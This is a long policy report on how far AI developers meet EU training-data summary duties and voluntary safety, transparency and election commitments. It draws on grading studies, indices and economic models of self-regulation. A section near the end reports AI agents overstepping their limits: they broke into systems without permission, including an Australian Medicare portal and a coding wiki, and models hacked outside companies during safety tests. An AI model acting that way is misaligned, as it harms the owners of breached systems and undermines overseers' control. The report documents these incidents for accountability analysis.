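Even a complete form gives limited information, and nobody audits the answers. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, points out that providers have to state whether they used a type of source, but not how much of it they used. A company that licensed one small archive ticks the same box as one that licensed nearly everything. SmolLM3, a small open model, falls into the same size band for text as Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

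### When the summaries appeared

On 9 December 2025, the think tank Open Future reported that it had seen no meaningful summaries for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or the 3-series models from the French company Mistral. Each developer had published a short passage about training data in its other documentation. OpenAI's was a single sentence mentioning public internet data, data from partners, and data from users, trainers and researchers. All three companies had signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, so they almost certainly knew about the duty to publish summaries.

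Some much smaller developers published summaries sooner. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a January 2026 search that found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI. The search also found a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, but nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In March, the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* still reported none from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

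Several large developers published their training data summaries in the last weeks before fines became possible. Google launched Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025 (Fortune, 2025), but its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) is dated 2 July 2026. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 is dated three days before the Commission's powers began. Its summary for GPT-5.5 is dated about a month earlier, according to AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026).

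| Model | On the market | Earliest known summary | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 2 July 2026 | 226 days |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 30 July 2026 | 231 days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | 26 June 2026 | 64 days |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 23 July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 1 day |

The true gaps may be slightly shorter, because each document gives only the date of its last update. OpenAI labels its current GPT-5.5 summary "v1" and dates it 29 July, although the lab had already graded a version from June. An earlier version of the GPT-5.2 summary may also have existed. But when Maynard counted summaries shortly before enforcement began, he found them for only eleven models from seven providers, and GPT-5.5 was the only OpenAI model among them.

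Anthropic quickly published a summary for Opus 5 (AI Accountability Lab, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026), nine days before fines became possible. AI Accountability Lab found no summary for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released on 24 November 2025 (*Claude Opus 4.5*). It also found none for Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5, though their successors have summaries. Anthropic seems to have started with its newer models and not gone back to the older ones, whereas OpenAI did go back to publish a summary for GPT-5.2.

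The duty to publish a summary for GPT-5.2 was the same in December as in July, and the main difference was that fines were approaching. Four models are a small sample, but the dates suggest that these companies responded more to the start of enforcement than to the start of the duty.

### How the AI Accountability Lab grades them

Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab, which grades every summary it finds. Their method splits the form into 242 questions, such as whether the provider gives its name and whether the listed datasets are identifiable. An evaluator scores each answer as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), and a second person checks the scores.

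The AI Accountability Lab gives each summary one grade for transparency, which covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and another for usefulness, which reflects how easily people can find and understand the information. Its *Methodology* assigns each question a weight from 1 to 25. If a summary were graded on only two questions, with weights of 25 and 1, failing only the first would give it a score of 4%, and failing only the second 96%. A score of 95% or more earns an A+, 50% to 60% a C, and less than 25% an F.

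In the January sample, the Swiss AI Initiative's Apertus models scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had graded 64 summaries. Seven received an A+ for usefulness, all from smaller developers: Pleias, the Swiss AI Initiative, OpenLLM France and Bria AI. Another 27 scored below a C, including every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

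In its summary for GPT-5.2, OpenAI lists types of site, such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals", where the most relevant domain names should go. It names one public dataset, Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, without specifying which of its many versions it used. On whether it has commercial licensing agreements with rightsholders, OpenAI ticks "Other" instead of yes or no, and describes "broad partnerships". A local newspaper could learn the name of OpenAI's crawler, which would let it block the crawler in future, but not whether OpenAI had trained on its articles. The AI Accountability Lab reported in August that no provider had disclosed the specific websites it crawled.

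The grades depend on some debatable choices. The researchers set the weights by their own judgement and had not yet tested the method with copyright holders or regulators. They treat optional fields as mandatory to reward providers that disclose more. A provider can therefore lose points for leaving out something it was free to omit, so a low grade doesn't prove a breach of the Act. They also skip questions that don't apply. Bria, which reports using only licensed data, scored well partly because the form requires little information about such data. The researchers assume that a summary is accurate unless it contradicts itself, so a high grade doesn't prove that the provider told the truth.

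### Why the two counts are not a trend

By 7 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries and considered 20 missing. By early December, it had found 80 and considered 46 missing. The share it had found fell slightly, from 66% to 63%, but this doesn't mean compliance got worse.

Developers released new models between the two dates, and the lab also planned to change how it counts models. In August it said it would in future count variants such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol as separate models, each needing a summary, even though one summary may legally be enough for both. A stricter counting rule can increase the number of missing summaries even if companies don't change what they publish.

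The lab's counts of found and missing summaries also cover different groups of models. The 80 summaries found include several for models whose providers have until August 2027, but the lab doesn't count such models as missing if they have no summary. The missing list is incomplete, too. In August the lab mentioned Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as comparable to leading American ones, but neither list included a Moonshot model in December. Some summaries that the lab found after August may have been online earlier, since summaries are hard to find.

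The lists are more informative about individual companies. Google accounts for 14 of the 46 entries on the list of missing summaries, Anthropic for six and OpenAI for four, though Google's summary for the "Gemini 3 Pro family" might cover some of its 14. IBM has four models on that list and none on the list of summaries found. In August, the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December it had also found summaries from ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek.

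### Models that had until 2027

A company that publishes a summary for a model still in its grace period is doing more than the law yet requires. Microsoft has done this repeatedly. AI Accountability Lab's *Phi-4* (2026) dates the model's release to 12 December 2024 and its summary to 24 November 2025. Microsoft's summary for the Phi-3 models (2025) gives a release date of 21 May 2024 and a last update of 10 December 2025. Both summaries are dated about twenty months before the deadline. The lab also lists summaries for three models from 2023 (Phi-1, Phi-1.5 and Phi-2) and for several variants of Phi-3 and Phi-4 that Microsoft released before August 2025.

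No other large provider on the lab's list has clearly done the same. OpenAI's summaries begin with GPT-5.2, and Google's begin with Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 4. Meta has published summaries for its recent Muse models but not for its older Llama models. Adobe and Midjourney are harder to classify because the lab lists their summaries under the names of product families that include older versions. Hugging Face, a smaller developer, published a summary early for SmolLM3, which it had released in July 2025.

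Microsoft's summary for Phi-4 scored 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness, the lowest grades of any summary the lab has evaluated. Microsoft left out whole sections and answered the form's question about public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues weren't sure that Microsoft meant the document as an official summary, because it has a different title.

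Microsoft's documents are evidence that a large company can produce at least a basic summary for an old model well before it has to. They also show how little a provider may disclose when it complies early. The other large providers are not in breach for waiting, but their delay suggests that few of them will publish before they are required to.

### Other explanations for the delay

Providers had little time to prepare at first, because the European Commission published the form, in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began. The short notice reasonably excuses OpenAI's delay with GPT-5, which it released on 7 August. It hardly excuses the delays with Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which came out roughly four months after the form, and it doesn't explain a further delay of seven months. Four small organisations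 had completed their summaries by January.

Some requirements were also unclear. The MLex article *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported doubts about the scope of the rule on listing the top 10% of domains. According to Blankvoort and colleagues, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January 2026 that they were still working to understand the requirements, and Mistral didn't reply. But a company unsure about one field could still ask the AI Office for help or publish the rest. When OpenAI published, it answered the question about domains with general categories, which it could have done in December. Its summaries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 share nearly all their wording, so the second can't have taken much extra work.

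Some summaries may also have existed without anyone finding them. There is no central register, and the AI Accountability Lab came across some almost by accident. OpenAI had put its summaries on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation. This probably explains some missing entries, but not why Google and OpenAI said in January that they were still studying the requirements instead of pointing to a finished document.

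Maynard argues that most of the absent companies were relying on the 2027 deadline. That explanation holds for models such as Llama 3.1, but not for Mistral's 3-series, released in December 2025, or for Claude Opus 4.5, unless their developers could trace them to a training run before the cut-off.

Open Future offered a less charitable explanation at the time, suggesting that developers were delaying before enforcement began and waiting for somebody else to publish first. It also suspected that they were reluctant to confirm that they all train on mostly the same public data. The dates of the later summaries fit the suggestion of delay well. The suspicion about shared data is harder to test, because the developers still haven't published the lists of domains that would confirm or refute it.

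### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as "very cooperative". Mätzler's firm represents providers of general-purpose models, so it saw this approach from their side.

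Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a training data summary or had not answered earlier informal questions about copyright. She didn't name the companies. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and fine the company if it fails to answer that.

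Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. The Dublin researchers asked the four small developers to discuss their grades, and only the Swiss AI Initiative had responded by the time they wrote their paper. Although it had the best scores, it accepted the faults the researchers had found and said it would take them into account in its next summary.

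## How far AI developers have kept their voluntary commitments

The promises that AI developers made to the White House in 2023 were not legally binding, unlike training data summaries, which were a legal duty even in the year when nobody could fine a company for failing to provide one. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House set up no system for checking whether they did.

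### The White House commitments

The companies promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on what their models can do, research risks to society and apply AI to problems such as climate change.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed all sixteen signatories. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and searched for what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company got one point for an indicator if its own documents showed it had done what the indicator describes, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They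 agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53% (the paper's abstract gives 54%). OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple got 13%, though it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The six highest-scoring companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. They averaged 74%, and the other ten averaged 41%.

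The results for single indicators vary even more.

| What the companies promised | Companies with sufficient public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report uses their models are not suitable for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test for every type of risk the commitment names | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
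| Support efforts to help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Every company reported what its models can do, which it would probably have done anyway to sell them.

Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17%. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The commitment had three indicators, covering cybersecurity, insider threats and limits on staff access. Eleven companies got no points, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best with two out of three. The paper also gives the average as 22.9% in one place, but that cannot be right, because with eleven companies on zero and none above two points, the average could not exceed 21%.

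### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence. A company that runs a strict programme against insider threats but keeps it secret gets the same zero as a company with no programme. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and it accounts for seven of the 30 indicators. A company could therefore have kept the other seven commitments in private and scored zero on the remaining 23 indicators.

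Wang and colleagues accept this but think the method is fair, because the companies made their promises in public and control what they disclose. They also accept that publishing every detail of a security system would weaken it. But at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably disclose something too. Some of the eleven have a better excuse, because they largely don't develop models and so have few weights to protect. The 17% is good evidence that the public can't check this promise, but much weaker evidence that companies broke it.

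The method can also be too generous. Half of the signatories don't make audio or image models, and many companies got full scores for marking such content because they had none. Among the eight that do make these models, the average was still 84%. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

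A company could do little and still comply with the promise to reward people who report flaws. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first companies signed, reported that OpenAI's reward programme excluded problems with its models. Programmes at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said that even such a programme "arguably complies with the commitment" because the wording was vague. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI both points for its programme. OpenAI may have improved it by the end of 2024, or their test may have been easier to pass than Stein-Perlman's.

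### Testing by outsiders before release

Several leading developers have kept their promise to let outsiders test models before release. Although no law required it, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US government's AI Safety Institute access to their models. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, and published the results. Amazon (2025) told the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute at New York University, that it had worked with other companies on ways to test its Nova models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

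This cooperation has lasted. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a range of outside testers. The institute, a nonprofit, campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, so it has no obvious reason to favor the company.

The promise didn't specify how thorough the tests had to be. Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal testing of GPT-4o in a single week. Outside tests can also go wrong. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Anthropic's models hacked outside companies in three cases during safety tests. Anthropic attributed all three to a contractor, Irregular, which had mistakenly left the models with internet access. Irregular said it had fixed the problem and was writing new standards for safe testing.

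### Safety frameworks after the Seoul summit

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework, like those California now requires, explaining what the company would do if a model became too dangerous. This promise is easier to check than most of those made to the White House, because it required a public document by a fixed date, the Paris summit of February 2025.

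Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published frameworks before they signed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in early February 2025, just before the deadline. xAI published only a draft by the deadline. The draft covered future models, and xAI promised a revised version within three months. The revised version is dated 20 August 2025, more than three months late. Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, did not publish a framework by the deadline.

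The Future of Life Institute checked again in June 2026. Of the nine companies it assesses, all except Alibaba and DeepSeek had signed the Seoul commitments. Five of the seven signatories had published a framework, but Mistral and Z.ai still had not, sixteen months after the deadline. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which may require it to show a framework to the AI Office, but that would not fulfil its Seoul commitment to publish one.

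Anthropic and Meta described their published frameworks as mostly in operation, while the institute lists those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. No company scored above a B- for the quality of its framework. The reviewers criticised the lack of measurable risk thresholds and independent audits. Four of the five companies have weakened earlier promises to pause development if a model becomes too dangerous.

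### Models released before their safety reports

Developers usually report the results of safety tests in a model card or system card. Under the White House commitments, companies promised such a report for every significant new model in scope. In 2025 three prominent models came out without one.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later, on 16 April. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the first release was experimental and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. But Google had opened the model to ordinary users within days, so they faced any risks before they could read about them. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

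OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it would not get one because it was "not a frontier model". This is a better defence than Google's, because the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than the best existing ones, and OpenAI already had stronger reasoning models.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published its model card on 20 August, six weeks later. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but in the meantime nobody outside could see the results. xAI had not signed the White House commitments, though it had promised in Seoul to be open about how it handled risks.

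All three replies depend on how a company classifies its own release or on tests that outsiders can't see. California has since removed some of this discretion by requiring transparency reports for new frontier models.

### The AI Pact

The AI Pact, the European Commission's set of pledges to comply early with the EU AI Act, is the voluntary scheme most relevant to exempt systems. When the first hundred or so companies signed in September 2024, the core pledges were to adopt a strategy for complying with the Act, to identify systems likely to count as high-risk, and to teach staff about AI. Teaching staff about AI became a legal duty in February 2025, so that pledge was voluntary for only about four months.

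Nobody appears to have published a review of the pact like the one by Wang and colleagues. The number of signatories doesn't show how many have changed a product. The pledge to identify high-risk systems is especially hard to check because a company can keep its list private. A provider of hiring tools, for example, could use its list to decide which products to improve first, or to decide which ones to launch before December 2027 and then leave unchanged.

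The best-documented example of early compliance with the Act is Microsoft's publication of training data summaries for general-purpose models long before its deadline. There is no comparable public evidence for high-risk systems such as hiring tools, although Recital 178 encourages their providers to comply early.

### Promises about elections

In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed an accord in Munich to limit deceptive AI content in that year's elections. Their eight commitments included detecting and labelling such content, assessing their models for election risks, educating voters and being open about their policies.

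The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed what the companies reported about their progress. About 85% of them answered a letter from US Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, fewer than half provided an update for the accord's website that September, and only 12 of the 27 answered a request from the Brennan Center in December. When companies did report, they covered on average about two-thirds of the eight commitments. Six companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, reported all three times.

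The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rates each commitment as met, partly met or not met, and accepts the companies' statements as true. Of the "not met" ratings, 65.5% went to companies that had filed no report, and the rest to companies whose reports left out a commitment. Anthropic, for instance, described its work on seven commitments in its reply to Senator Mark Warner but not on the eighth, educating the public.

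Google's ratings also show how much depended on the wording of a report. For the same commitment to educate the public, Google got "partly met" for its website update, which mentioned media literacy only in general terms, and "met" for its letter to Warner, which listed specific projects and a €25 million contribution. The review is therefore a better guide to whether companies reported on their promises than to whether they kept them. But openness was one of the eight commitments, so a company that never reported arguably broke at least that one.

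The accord covered only the 2024 elections. Verified Voting (2026), a US group that works on election technology, has since signed an open letter asking companies to commit to it for future elections.

### Two indices and their trends

The studies of the White House and election promises each measured compliance once. Two other projects measure companies repeatedly, but they assess general conduct as well as specific promises.

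*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models, from training data to effects on society. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Changes in method partly explain both the rise and the fall. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, which disclosed information the companies had never published before. In 2025 the researchers revised the indicators, added companies such as xAI and DeepSeek, and had to collect the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral.

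New companies can't explain the whole decline, because several of the older ones also scored lower. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost between two and six points, which the new indicators could easily account for, but OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had published before. In 2024, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs published how much computation and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. So transparency probably declined at some large developers, though by less than the fall from 58 to 40 suggests.

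The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers safety more broadly. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts read the evidence on 37 indicators and graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment and governance. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked.

| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
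| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four got worse grades and only Meta improved. A one-step change could easily come from the graders, since one expert joined the panel between editions. The institute also added indicators for serious safety incidents and military work, which could lower a company's grade even if the company changed nothing. The longer trend is better for the leading companies. In the first edition, from 2024, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*.

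The index partly reflects the institute's own views about policy. The institute organised a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, and one indicator is whether a company has endorsed it. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company could reasonably decline to do either and still keep every promise it had made.

### OpenAI's incident reports

The companies also promised the White House that they would share information about risks with governments and each other. In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, repeatedly broke into systems they had no permission to use. By 16 October the company had published reports on 19 cases of agents misbehaving, according to Fortune, most of them from May or June. No law clearly required OpenAI to publish these reports, which have given outsiders an unusually detailed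 view of such failures.

But OpenAI chose what to publish and when. In June one of its agents broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The government learned of this only in September. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the delay angered Australian officials. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, though he regarded the breach's direct effects as minor. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that also show delays in Canberra, so OpenAI may not be responsible for the whole delay before the public found out.

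Agents also took over a German-language wiki about coding, reportedly making more than 15,000 edits from mid-May. Outside researchers documented this before OpenAI had disclosed it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The company said it chose not to publish the case because it resembled others it had already shared, but admitted it was "past time" to set standards for when to disclose such incidents.

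OpenAI could not have reported some incidents because it didn't know about them. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that OpenAI's staff learned of one breakout only in July, when the AI platform Hugging Face announced that unknown AI models had hacked it. In September, outside researchers said that OpenAI's agents had reached at least twelve more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). The 19 published cases are therefore a minimum, and nobody outside the company can tell what share of all incidents they represent.

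OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute earlier in the year that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Anthropic has written procedures for reporting incidents to authorities where the law requires it, and Google DeepMind says it aims to tell governments if a model poses a serious risk that it can't reduce. The institute found no such commitment from xAI or Mistral.

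Wang and colleagues had given OpenAI full credit for sharing information with governments because of its agreement with the US AI Safety Institute. That agreement covered access to models for testing, so it did not help a foreign government whose system an agent had broken into. California's narrow duty to report incidents would probably not have helped either, since the reports go to the state, not the victim.

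### The promises compared

The table shows what each result measures, since few of the reviews could observe a company's conduct directly.

| Promise | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Public evidence for 30 indicators, end of 2024 | 53% on average, from 13% (Apple) to 83% (OpenAI) |
| Protect model weights (White House) | Public evidence for three indicators | 17% on average, with 11 of 16 companies at zero |
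| Let outsiders test models (White House) | Published tests and agreements | Kept by several leading developers, with varying thoroughness |
| Report on significant new models (White House) | Time from release to safety report | About three weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro; no report for GPT-4.1, which OpenAI considered out of scope |
| Publish a safety framework (Seoul, 2024) | Frameworks from seven signatories, June 2026 | Five published, two still missing |
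| Prepare early for the EU AI Act (AI Pact) | No public measure | Unknown |
| Limit deceptive AI content in elections, 2024 | Companies' own reports | 85% answered a senator, and 12 of 27 answered the Brennan Center |
| Share information about risks (White House) | OpenAI's incident disclosures, 2026 | 19 cases published by mid-October, but Australia waited from June to September |

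## Why voluntary commitments hold or fail

Some AI developers have kept promises that cost them money, and others have missed, dropped or rewritten theirs. Economists who study pollution argue that companies act voluntarily when they expect a law to be passed otherwise, which explains part of this record.

### The threat of a law

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator and a polluter that bargain while a possible law hangs over them. A journal version followed as *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). Put simply, the company accepts a voluntary measure if

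V ≤ p × L

where V is the cost of the measure, p is the probability that lawmakers will otherwise pass a law, and L is the cost of complying with that law. With a 30% chance of a law that would cost 100, the company accepts measures costing up to 30.

The regulator must also prefer a deal to waiting for the law. Suppose the law would bring 100 units of protection, the regulator expects 30 units from waiting, and a company free to choose its own methods gets two units of protection for each unit it spends. If the company spends 15, it provides the 30 units the regulator expects from waiting. If it spends 30, it provides 60. Where the two sides settle depends on who bargains better. In this model, voluntary agreements can therefore be good or bad for the environment, depending partly on bargaining power and on how serious the threat of a law is.

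If an old hiring tool is permanently exempt, its provider faces no cost from the law (L is zero). Segerson and Miceli's model then implies that the provider would spend nothing voluntarily. This is an inference from the model, since Segerson and Miceli did not write about exempt products, and nobody has yet tested it on AI systems.

In practice, the threat of losing an exemption is small but real, because lawmakers can end one, as the US Congress did for old chemicals in 2016. In the earlier example, full compliance cost the provider €300,000, and a correction that made the tool fairer to older applicants cost €30,000. If the provider sees a 5% chance that the EU will end the exemption, its expected cost is €15,000, which is less than the cost of the correction. A single correction would also hardly affect whether the EU ends the exemption.

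Free riding is a problem in any industry with more than one company. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that faces an emissions tax unless it meets a common target. Suppose the tax would cost each of ten companies 50, and the industry can avoid it if six of them spend 40 each on cutting emissions. Each of the six has a reason to stay in, because if one leaves, the industry misses the target and they all pay the higher cost of the tax. The other four pay nothing. An agreement can therefore survive free riding, but the companies that stay out do better than those that join.

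### What the model leaves out

Companies have other reasons to do more than the law requires. Delmas and Terlaak's *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* mentions lighter regulation, but also the chance to learn new skills before competitors do and to impress customers. A provider that plans to replace its exempt hiring tool in 2029 will have to meet the AI Act's requirements then, so it may benefit from practising on the old one.

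Reputation can also sustain voluntary effort without a threat from lawmakers. In Cavaliere (1999), *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation*, a monopolist that sells to consumers only once has a reason to cut environmental quality, because consumers can't see that quality when they buy. Repeated sales can give it a reason to build a reputation for quality. Reputation works less well for a hiring tool. The employer buys the tool, but rejected applicants bear most of the harm, and neither can easily tell whether it treats people fairly. Discrimination law partly makes up for this by giving the employer a reason to demand test results from the provider.

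Employees can also hold companies to their commitments, especially where a few researchers are hard to replace. Anthropic promises its employees several channels for reporting breaches of its safety policy, protection from retaliation, and no contract terms that prevent them from raising safety concerns publicly. At a small vendor of hiring software, employees are less likely to monitor whether the company keeps its promises, and journalists are less likely to publish what they find.

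### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried voluntary commitments without penalties on a large scale. In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the industry's main US trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care, which required its members to adopt codes on pollution and safety (Lenox, 2004, *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*). Jennifer Nash, who reviewed such codes, found that trade associations impose them only in industries that the public considers unsafe or doesn't trust.

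King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used data from 1987 to 1996 to compare toxic emissions from US chemical plants inside and outside the industry association's self-regulation programme. The whole industry was getting cleaner, but members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. The association had no outside auditors at the time, so a company could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it required.

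The comparison doesn't prove that joining slowed companies down, since those that joined may have differed from the rest in other ways. But Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) later used a different method and also found no benefit. They estimated that participating companies' plants released about 16% more toxic air pollution, weighted by harm, than comparable plants.

The industry responded by adding checks. Its spokesman said in the Duke Chronicle (2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. King later concluded more generally, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes discipline their members through the threat of regulation or pressure from campaign groups, and have someone impartial check compliance.

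Reviews of other voluntary environmental programmes are lukewarm. Mazurek, in *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms*, counted 42 US federal initiatives since 1988, with more than 7,000 participants by 1998. These figures, like the number of signatories to the EU's AI Pact, measure interest in the programmes rather than their results. The OECD's *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy* (2003) found that most programmes met their targets but few achieved much more than would have happened anyway, which easy targets would explain.

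A voluntary agreement can also remove the threat that produced it. Böhringer and Rutherford report that several wealthy countries suspended plans for carbon taxes after industries made voluntary agreements. In Segerson and Miceli's terms, this lowers p, the probability of legislation, which weakens the industries' reason to keep their promises.

### Races between AI developers

Developers of advanced AI are also under pressure to break expensive promises, because a company that keeps them may fall behind one that doesn't. Suppose two developers can each be careful or rush. The table shows what the first developer gains in each case.

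| First developer | If the other is careful | If the other rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Is careful | 3 | 0 |
| Rushes | 4 | 1 |

Each company does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and get 1, when both would get 3 by being careful. A promise to be careful doesn't change these payoffs. If both sign an agreement under which a company that rushes loses 2, rushing yields 2 against a careful rival and minus 1 against a rushing one, so being careful is better in both cases. Each company also has a reason to sign if the other does, because each then gets 3 instead of 1.

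*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han and colleagues, 2022) studied a more elaborate version in which many developers adapt to what works for others. Voluntary agreements reduced unsafe behaviour when developers that broke them faced sanctions. Punishing every developer that took risks could do harm, because it also slowed development where speed would have benefited society. The result favours letting companies choose whether to join an agreement and penalising those that break it.

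*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) found that the danger can grow with the number of competitors and with how much each knows about the others' progress. The second finding complicates the usual advice that AI companies should disclose more, though it applies to disclosures about capabilities rather than safety measures.

The payoffs in these models are assumptions. Real companies also suffer from their own accidents, which makes rushing less attractive than in the table. The models also assume that someone can tell when a developer has broken its promise, but outsiders often can't.

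### How two companies changed their safety policies

Anthropic has published the most detailed record of how a voluntary policy changes. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risks, first appeared in September 2023 and had gone through nine versions by July 2026. OpenAI published its counterpart, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025.

| Company and date | Earlier promise | Later text | Company's reason |
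|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full tests every three months | Every six months | Short intervals led to rushed tests |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release only models that score "medium" risk or lower with safeguards in place | Release highly capable models if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The old way of scoring safeguards was flawed |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Protect models against theft by most insiders | Sophisticated insiders no longer covered | Few employees could steal a model, and theft matters less for these risks |
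| Anthropic, February 2026 | No training or release without adequate safeguards, with limited exceptions | No such promise if rivals go ahead without them | One company that pauses alone may not make the world safer |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Show the unredacted risk report to all staff with regular clearance | Show it to at least 200 employees | Some information is too sensitive for a growing company to share so widely |

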